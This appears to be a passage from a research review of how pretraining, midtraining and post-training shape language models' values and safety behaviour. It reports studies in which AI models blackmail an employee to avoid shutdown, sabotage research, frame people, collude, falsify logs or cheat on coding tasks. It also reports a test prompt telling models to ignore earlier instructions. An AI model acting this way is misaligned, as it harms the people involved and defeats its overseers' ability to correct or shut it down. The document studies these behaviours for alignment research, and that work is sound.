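Late stages can still have a sizeable effect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two SFT datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a language model. The researchers asked each checkpoint 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the position in question.

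Supervised fine-tuning of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These results match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both models started from the same base, so the fine-tuning data caused the difference between them.

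Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that preference optimisation rarely changes the values set by SFT. This is mostly right for standard preference data, but somewhat too strong. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, support rose by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate change, both larger than the rise in support that Alpaca caused.

Where preference optimisation did little, this was largely because of the data. In the usual datasets, the chosen and rejected responses tend to differ in style but express much the same values. The researchers therefore built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with a supportive and an opposing response. When the supportive responses were the chosen ones, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, an RL method that penalises the model for moving away from its SFT version, still changed almost nothing, although it had more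 effect when they weakened the penalty. The model's values could therefore still change after SFT, but the usual preference data provided little training signal to change them, and PPO's penalty limited how far they moved.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the order of the stages as well. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. From these they built 11 training sets in which the first group's opinions made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is the kind of RL described earlier, which compares each response with others in its group. Their measure is

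agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

If 70% of the training examples express the first group's opinions, a model that reflected its data would score 0.7. On questions covered by the training, all five sequences pushed the models further towards the majority than their data did. The choice of sequence affected this exaggeration more than the choice of base model did. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came after DPO and strong when the order was reversed. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model put so much probability on one answer that the responses GRPO compares tend to agree. When they all agree, their advantages are zero, which leaves GRPO with little training signal.

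They also tested whether later training could undo a preference, starting with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought all of them back to 0.5. DPO on balanced data left them close to their starting values, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach 0.5. When the sequence included GRPO, some versions never reached 0.5 with any mixture.

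Even when later training did remove a preference, the models differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers. The researchers told models with neutral scores to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. After two stages of training, models that had been neutral all along changed 58% of the answers in question, while models that had started with a clear preference and later lost it changed only 5% to 7%. As with the music data, the first stage had a lasting effect that was not visible in the final score.

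The exaggeration also appeared with other seeds and when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. But the training sets contained 25 rewordings of each survey question, which is far more direct than the way most assistants pick up opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues always began with SFT, because the base models needed it to answer in the right format, and they did not score the base models beforehand. Bhatia and colleagues also do not examine pretraining's contribution. Both studies are therefore good evidence about how post-training stages affect each other, but they can't show what share of an assistant's values comes from post-training as a whole.

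Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds of version behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat at programming and 50,000 prompts from real users. RL and the other late stages therefore seem to add little to these behaviours in Gemini. The team had not expected this result and does not claim that it applies to other models.

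Leaving RL out of the final run may not remove its influence if the SFT answers come from an earlier model that went through RL, because habits from that RL can enter the new model through SFT. The experiment with different sources of answers suggests that this happens with some habits.

### When a behaviour needs both stages

Two studies with the same first author show how a late stage of training can appear to create a behaviour when it mainly brings out one that was already there. In both, the researchers put a misleading cue in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and count how often a model abandons a correct answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave base models the same chat prompts as their post-trained versions. Four of the five base models abandoned correct answers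 no more than 4% as often as their post-trained versions did, and the researchers concluded that alignment training largely shapes this weakness.

In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in the chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, they often gave in to misleading cues. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a cue. In the chat format, the fine-tuned model gave in at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT model, which had been trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect.

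So few examples, with no cues in them, are unlikely to have taught the model to follow cues. Fine-tuning taught the model to treat a chat prompt as a question to answer, which selected a behaviour the base model already had. A developer who looked through the 200 examples for signs of sycophancy would find none.

Later stages still affect how strong the behaviour is. The cue's influence grew between DPO and the end of RL in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, but RL had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so it is a poor test of whether size matters. Meta's own assistant was clearly less susceptible to the cue than the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, although both were built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base.

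Pretraining can also affect how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in an artificial pretraining set from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned each model on a narrow kind of misconduct. On the easiest task, misconduct spread to other areas at a rate of 15% to 18% whatever the share. On the hardest, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share increased, an effect that testing only the easiest task would have missed.

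### Cost and small models

Itzhak and colleagues needed about 5 days for each OLMo run and 10 for each T5 run, on four GPUs, or about 360 GPU-days for all 12 models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 spent 47 days in the stages before post-training, which is as many as 48,000 GPU-days. Crossing two pretraining datasets at that size, with three seeds each, would take six such runs.

Researchers therefore tend to vary post-training in large models and pretraining in small ones. This makes the two kinds of evidence hard to compare. A common rule of thumb is

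computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this measure, pretraining Olmo 3 7B took about 30,000 times as much computation as pretraining Feng and colleagues' 135-million-parameter model.

A small model may be unable to show the behaviour at all. After its usual SFT, Olmo never blackmailed anyone in Google DeepMind's test, but its reasoning showed that it almost never noticed the opportunity. If researchers had used Olmo to find out which data causes blackmail, they would have concluded that none of the datasets did.

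Effects can also change with model size. Mixing web text into post-training improved the balance between learning new material and retaining the old at 135 million parameters, but helped less at 1 billion. The link between similar data and midtraining gains was strongest in the smallest models. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's study of leaked test questions, larger models showed opposite trends after SFT and RL.

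Small experiments may also mix data in unrealistic proportions. Feng and colleagues' largest music dataset had 300 million tokens, equal to 3% of their pretraining text. For Olmo 3 7B, 3% would be about 178 billion tokens, but its midtraining included only 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data. An effect that appears only when the relevant data makes up several per cent of the total may not occur in a real model, although a larger model may learn more from each example.

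Researchers can use less compute by starting from a checkpoint saved just before the stage in question and training two versions from there, as the Olmo team did when it ran midtraining with and without instruction data. This works with a full-size model, but it can't test anything the model learned before the checkpoint. To test earlier data, researchers can run the same comparison on smaller models of three or four sizes and see how the effect changes. The result is reasonable evidence about a larger model if the effect holds steady or grows from 100 million to several billion parameters, but probably not if it shrinks with each increase in size.

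## Does text about AI in pretraining make models misbehave?

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie to people, seek power or resist being switched off, including science fiction and research on how real systems might fail. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on such writing learns to predict that AI systems will behave badly, and then behaves badly itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI system. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put forward the hypothesis under this name in March 2025, though he calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. If the hypothesis is right, some misconduct could come from a corpus that contains no assistant transcripts.

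The proposed mechanism resembles the persona selection model: a prompt that calls the model an AI brings out the kind of character it met in earlier descriptions of AI. For this to work, the model must apply third-person descriptions to its own first-person answers, which researchers call out-of-context learning. *Alignment Pretraining* gives the name "alignment prior" to what the base model has learned to expect of an AI:

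alignment prior = P(action | situation, "You are an AI")

The hypothesis makes a narrower prediction than the persona selection model, and researchers can test it by retraining. If they change only the text about AI, the model's behaviour as an AI should change.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research ran this test for *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each model cost about $35,000 to train.

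They compared four versions of the model. The unfiltered one trained on ordinary web text, including any text about AI. For the filtered one, they used a list of keywords to remove about 9% of the pretraining data and 8% of the midtraining data, and replaced it with more of the remaining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's documents show an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing a harmful action, while the other's show it choosing the aligned action, often after considering the harmful one.

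The team measured misconduct with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. All four models practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the answer format should not have hidden what they had learned.

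These are the percentages of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

The filtered model is the best evidence about ordinary web text. Its lower scores can't be due to ignorance alone, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. However, the filter removed much more than stories of AI misbehaving. It rejected any page that mentioned "large language models" or OpenAI, as well as pages that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". Terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the alarming stories or other text about AI raised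 the unfiltered model's score.

Part of the gap may also come from the way the models answered. Small models often favour the first or second option whatever it contains, and the unfiltered model did this most. The team asked every question in both orders, so an answer chosen by position is misaligned half the time. If a share b of answers depends on position and the rest have a misaligned rate of m, then

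measured rate = b/2 + (1 − b) · m

For most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so b is at most 0.2. That much position bias would raise a true rate of 31% to about 35%. To reach 45%, the model would have to choose nearly three-quarters of its answers by position, so there is probably a real difference as well.

The added documents give less support to the harmful half of the hypothesis, that text about misaligned AI makes models misbehave. Billions of tokens of such text raised the rate by only 6 points on the questions they were written about, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. The team trained each version once, and its error estimates of 1 or 2 points come from varying the prompt, so they don't include the chance differences between training runs that we saw with cognitive biases. The web may already contain so much of this material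 that adding more makes little difference.

The aligned documents had a far larger effect, and it extended to the textbook questions. But those questions have the same format and author as the others, and cover much the same subjects. The team also rewrote old novels to include a kind and reliable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories supplied more tokens than the midtraining share of the aligned documents, yet they worked much less well. The aligned documents also had little effect on the models' scores on a general personality test. The models seem to have learned how an AI should answer this type of dilemma, rather than acquiring a better character in general.

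### What remains after post-training

The team then gave all the models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. It also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. The next table shows the results for the article questions. For the right-hand column, the team prompted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

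| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 42% |
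| Misaligned | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 43% |

The model with aligned documents throughout had an advantage of 36 points before post-training and 25 points after it. The safety examples in the post-training data dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions are about topics such as deception and power-seeking. Post-training on those topics might have reduced the advantage further.

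Two finished models from the Allen Institute suggest that this is possible. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13%, although both are older than the synthetic documents. They differ from the Geodesic models in too many ways for us to say why. But a finished assistant trained on ordinary web text about AI can evidently avoid a high score on this test.

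The result in the fifth row is awkward because the model that had seen misaligned examples throughout ended up better than the one that had seen no added documents, at 21% against 34%. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Other researchers have similarly found that some exposure to toxic text in pretraining can help a model become less toxic later. However, this model's rate had already fallen steeply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The team found no clear explanation. The model's training data also came in a different order from that of the unfiltered model, which was a checkpoint from an earlier project. Each model was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

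The models that saw the documents only in midtraining allow a cleaner comparison, because they started from the unfiltered model's checkpoint. Half a billion tokens of misaligned examples raised the final rate from 34% to 42%, and the same amount of aligned examples lowered it to 14%. On the textbook questions, the rate rose from 31% to 38% with misaligned examples and fell to 13% with aligned ones. This is the study's best evidence that descriptions of AI can push a model in either direction, and that SFT and DPO don't cancel the effect. However, these examples were concentrated shortly before post-training, while most web text about AI is scattered across a corpus.

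*Alignment Pretraining* concludes that adding documents late gives most of the benefit. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, adding aligned documents only in midtraining gave about 80% of the improvement from adding them throughout. With no such prompt, it gave about half: the rate was 35% without added documents, 24% with them in midtraining and 13% with them throughout. The extra stage at the end did better than midtraining, at 15%. The models with documents throughout had 11 times as much synthetic text, so these figures can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more text. They do show that such text has more effect per token when it is added late.

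The team tested whether post-training had only covered up what the models learned earlier, in which case more training on something unrelated might bring it back. They fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them in both the good and the bad models, so the differences from pretraining and the changes from post-training both lasted.

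The aligned documents changed the model's usual answers but did not protect it against harmful fine-tuning. When the team trained the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none consistently resisted better than the rest.

Some of the same researchers later used midtraining to limit this kind of damage, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Their models gave risky advice much less often under an ordinary prompt, but the intervention didn't remove the behaviour. When the prompt contained an invented term from the training, the advice became about as misaligned as that of a comparison model without the intervention.

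### A test on a larger model

The Geodesic models were small, were trained without RL and could do little more than pick an answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model. OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and the third on neither.

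All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On the Geodesic questions, the models ranked as the hypothesis predicts, with the aligned version best and the misaligned version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the Geodesic models had.

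OpenAI then ran seven tests in which the models wrote free-form answers. The tests covered compliance with the company's rules for its models, a blackmail scenario, and real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, among other things. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five tests. The aligned version did better in the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs.

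On all seven tests, both versions scored at least as well as the model with no added documents. The hypothesis predicts the opposite for the misaligned version. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. Alternatively, the documents may make the model better at detecting when it is being tested. We can't use the comparison model to choose between these explanations, because it had no extra training at this point. A fairer control would have been trained on 340 million tokens about something else.

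In the last set of tests, the models carried out tasks as agents. Some tasks let them break rules in secret, and others were coding problems that were impossible to solve without cheating. The aligned version did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on one that required checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

RL affected scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did. As RL went on, scores improved on six of the seven chat tests, all except blackmail, even though none of the training was about safety. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more than pretraining, but not its expectation that practice at hard tasks will make models more power-seeking.

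### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments used documents from the same collection, but differed in most other respects:

| | Geodesic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | 0.34 billion tokens |
| When it entered | Throughout, in midtraining or at the end | After ordinary pretraining |
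| Share of the training mix | About 1%, or half in the extra stage | All of it |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and RL on reasoning, without safety examples |
| How it answered | Chose an option | Reasoned first |
| Main measure | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare results on the same measure. Both teams found an effect on the two-option questions, and only OpenAI ran chat and agent tests on models trained with these documents and then given reasoning RL. The Geodesic results already included signs that the effect might not generalise far, such as the failure of the rewritten novels. The choice of measure can therefore explain why OpenAI found so little effect outside the questions, but not why it found a smaller effect on the questions themselves.

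Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give another reason not to rely on a model's answers about its principles to predict its behaviour. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping service whose AI dispatchers follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version fine-tuned with 2% of examples favouring saving money over the charter followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet both versions talked about the charter in much the same way and endorsed it about equally often.

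A smaller dose seems unlikely to explain OpenAI's weaker result. The Geodesic models changed a great deal after half a billion tokens of late documents, and OpenAI's 340 million is not much less. A larger model might need more, especially if it has already trained on a lot of other text about AI. But the answers of OpenAI's three models to the questions differed in the expected order, so the documents had some effect.

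Mixing is harder to rule out. Geodesic always combined the synthetic documents with other text, while OpenAI used only synthetic documents for the whole stage. A model might treat synthetic documents that aren't mixed with other text as a separate kind of writing, with little bearing on how it should act in a conversation. In Geodesic's extra stage, half the text was synthetic and the effect was still strong, so if mixing matters, the effect must weaken as the synthetic share rises from half to all of the text. Neither team varied the synthetic share while keeping the timing and the number of synthetic tokens fixed.

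Timing may matter more than the Geodesic results suggest. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the dose in a way the Geodesic team did not. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, the future assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining. Another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage, and both then went through the same SFT.

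On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky action less often, while the model with late comments did no better than models that had never seen any. Early comments gave an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger one. Late comments were enough, however, to improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

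This seems to contradict the Geodesic finding that late documents work well. One possible explanation is that the Geodesic documents closely matched the test, and late training may be enough to teach a model how to answer familiar questions. It may need to learn values earlier for them to carry over to new situations. If so, OpenAI's documents came too late to affect the results of its chat and agent tests, and OpenAI suggests trying earlier insertion. But the comments directly demonstrated how the assistant should behave, whereas the Geodesic documents described other AIs. The benefit also shrank when the SFT answers didn't match the character in the comments, so it also depended on post-training. And like the Geodesic team, Minder and colleagues measured choices between two options and used no RL.

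That leaves post-training. Reasoning RL is the most obvious possible cause of the smaller effect on the questions, since it could have replaced habits learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues tested something similar with a 26-billion-parameter model. The charter documents raised charter-following choices by 34 points over a control when the last training step was SFT, but by 8 points when it was RL without reasoning. The model could still recall the charter, since versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted it and then chose the cheaper option anyway.

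However, OpenAI's models reasoned before answering, and Baines and colleagues found that RL reduced the effect of the documents only slightly for such models. They also ran most conditions only once, and their charter is a set of invented rules rather than a portrayal of how AI systems behave. Their results make RL a plausible explanation for what happened in OpenAI's experiment, but don't show that it was the cause. Reasoning alone may have reduced the effect, because a model that thinks through a dilemma can work out which action is acceptable and depends less on its first expectation of what an AI would do.

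None of these later studies repeats either experiment while changing only one of the differences between them. The Geodesic team has released its models and documents, so other researchers could post-train the same base models in three ways: with the original SFT and DPO, with reasoning RL that excludes safety examples, and with reasoning RL that includes them. If the gap on the two-option questions closed only after RL, that would settle one part of the disagreement. These models are too weak for most agent tests, so settling the other part would require a larger base model. Researchers would need to mix the documents into ordinary text at different points in pretraining and train a control model on the same amount of neutral text.

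## Can documents added in midtraining set a model's later conduct?

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested how AI models from several developers would behave in a fictional office. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns from it that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

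Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to work out where Claude's blackmail came from. They considered three explanations:

1. Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged it.
2. Other training, such as practice at coding, had encouraged it as a side effect.
3. Claude had picked it up in pretraining, and the safety training had left a gap in which it survived.

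They now think the third explanation is largely right. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the test gives the model an email account and a goal to pursue. In the terms used earlier, post-training *failed to remove* the behaviour.

### The evidence for a pretraining origin

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had mainly changed the character called Claude, and that under other names the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. The result suggests the safety training had limited reach, but it doesn't show where the misconduct came from, since a habit learned from coding tasks might also appear more often under another name.

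Other evidence comes from training base models on synthetic documents before fine-tuning, which amounts to midtraining. Fourteen million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A much larger collection that also included texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models with and without the documents then went through the same chat fine-tuning, so the documents caused the difference.

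This shows that what a model learns about AI before post-training can affect whether it blackmails people. But it doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

The 65% came from a model that had received only light fine-tuning on general chats, which suggests that the behaviour was common before any serious safety training. However, the chats came from Anthropic's own RL runs. In Google DeepMind's experiment with swapped answers, ordinary answers from one Gemini model passed on blackmail to another, so some of the 65% could have come from the chats. Fine-tuning the same base model on answers written by people would help to show how much.

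Kutasov and colleagues also took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and gave them RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The models' behaviour improved during RL, and the versions that started out better stayed better. This is fairly good evidence against the first explanation, that Anthropic's safety rewards encouraged blackmail, because blackmail should then have become more common. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of its safety-focused post-training lowered the rate only slightly before progress stopped, which fits the idea of a gap in the training.

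The second explanation is harder to dismiss, because the RL tasks in this experiment were about harmlessness. The experiment didn't test what long practice at coding and other practical work does to a model, and the AI Futures Project expects that kind of practice to produce a drive for power. Blackmail was the only one of seven chat tests on which OpenAI's models didn't improve during RL on reasoning tasks, which may be relevant. Measuring Claude's blackmail rate before and after its training on practical tasks would be a more direct test.

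Anthropic went further on social media and blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which is a narrower claim than that the behaviour came from pretraining. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, written by a critic of the company, offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have learned from stories about people blackmailing each other and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, encouraged by a plot in which the affair serves only as material for blackmail. Or RL may have given it a weak drive for power. In both cases, training on many positive stories could have outweighed the original cause.

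One commenter replied that the positive stories are still useful evidence, because they show that expectations from pretraining can affect Claude's conduct even after standard post-training. That seems right, but it supports only the general claim about pretraining, not the specific one about evil AIs. To test the specific claim, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without text about evil AIs, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with small models and a very broad filter. The news site Silicon Canals missed this distinction when it presented science fiction as the proven cause, and it issued a correction in October 2026.

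### What reduced the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour with further SFT. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
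| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Claude always does the right thing in the second and third rows. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it was writing, then deleted the instructions before training. These answers explained why the misconduct would be wrong, while many of the original ones ignored the opportunity for it. Examples of the same good conduct therefore had quite different effects depending on the reasons given with them.

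The advice data worked best for its size, although in those conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude takes no action. Another Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%. The advice data also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit more than training on test-like scenarios did.

These results weaken any argument that a behaviour came from the stage of training at which it was fixed. Three million tokens of SFT almost eliminated the misconduct in one model, and hundreds of millions of tokens of documents greatly reduced blackmail in another. By that reasoning, the blackmail would have come from both stages.

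Outsiders can't check most of this because they don't have Claude 4's pretraining data, rewards or base model. They can't measure the blackmail rate before post-training or repeat the experiments. They also can't tell how much these methods contributed to the better conduct of later models, because Anthropic changed its RL tasks, rewards and other training data at the same time.

The later models' scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the pretraining data for later models may have included information about the test.

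### The same fine-tuning with different results

Suppose an assistant's fine-tuning examples show it preferring cream cheese to Brie. It might prefer cream cheese because the cheese is cheap, because the cheese is typically American, or for no further reason. The examples are consistent with all three explanations, so what the model learns from them may depend on what it learned earlier in training.

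Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this ambiguity to test whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Write two specifications for the assistant. Both include the same cheese preferences, but one explains them by a concern for affordability and the other by a fondness for American things.
2. Generate a varied set of documents that discuss each specification, and train a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.
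3. Fine-tune both copies on identical conversations about cheese.
4. Ask about other subjects.

The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. An auditor who looked only at the fine-tuning data could not explain this difference, because that data was the same for both copies.

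Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and asked whether the documents really changed what the models learned from the cheese. The documents might simply make a model more pro-American by themselves. To separate the two effects, they calculated

interaction = (both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is the strength of the value in a model with that training. This is the same quantity as in the invented refusal example, where it was negative because the two ingredients did the same job. Here it should be positive, because the cheese conversations should have more effect on a model that has read the explanation.

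Each of the six models had one result for affordability and one for America. Six of these twelve results were clearly positive, one was barely so, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama itself had an interaction of 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability. Three of the models that had read the America documents were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the materials and trained each version once, while Li and colleagues used four seeds. Still, the evidence that documents can shift a model's values is stronger than the evidence that they change what it learns from ambiguous examples.

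Li and colleagues also tried the method on the kind of scenario that had led Claude to blackmail. Their specification for this explained how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations, with no email accounts or other tools. The strongest baseline was similar fine-tuning without the documents, in which the model also learned from written reasoning about the specification. These are the misconduct rates they reported, next to those that Baines and colleagues obtained when they tested the released models again:

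| Training | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 54% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 14% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 7% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

Fine-tuning alone improved Qwen2.5 only modestly, and adding the documents made a large difference. For Qwen3, fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the documents lowered the rate by a further 7 points in the original test and 3 in the new one. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero with or without the documents. So the documents partly substitute for fine-tuning data, and how much they appear to help depends on how much of that data the developer uses.

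Documents can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, models fine-tuned on risky advice gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time if they had gone through protective midtraining, and 49% of the time if they had not. On unrelated questions, the rates were 17% and 41%. A simpler method that changes only the prompts during fine-tuning worked better on the similar questions and about equally well on the unrelated ones.

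### When a few examples contradict the documents

In these experiments, the fine-tuning data either agreed with the documents or left the matter open. Real post-training data is unlikely to be so consistent. The charter experiments of Baines and colleagues show that even a small contradiction can have a large effect.

The model, GLM-4.5-Air, assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A charter ranks crews by criteria such as skill and how few voyages they have had that year, and never mentions cost. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew, and a control group on unrelated text. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples. In the basic version, the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew in every example. In other versions, the two differed in 164 of the examples (2%),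 which showed the dispatcher choosing one or the other.

The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the charter and the price pointed to different crews:

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Low-cost documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
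| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

With ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 53 points over the control. When 164 examples favoured the cheapest crew, the documents raised it by 8 points, and when all the examples favoured the charter, the documents made no difference. How much of the behaviour can be attributed to midtraining therefore depends on the examples as well as the documents.

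The same pattern appears when the effect is measured in odds. The documents multiply the odds of following the charter by about 15 in the first row and about 3 in the second. Increasing the charter text from 190 million tokens to a billion hardly helped the model with 164 conflicting examples, which then followed the charter 17% of the time.

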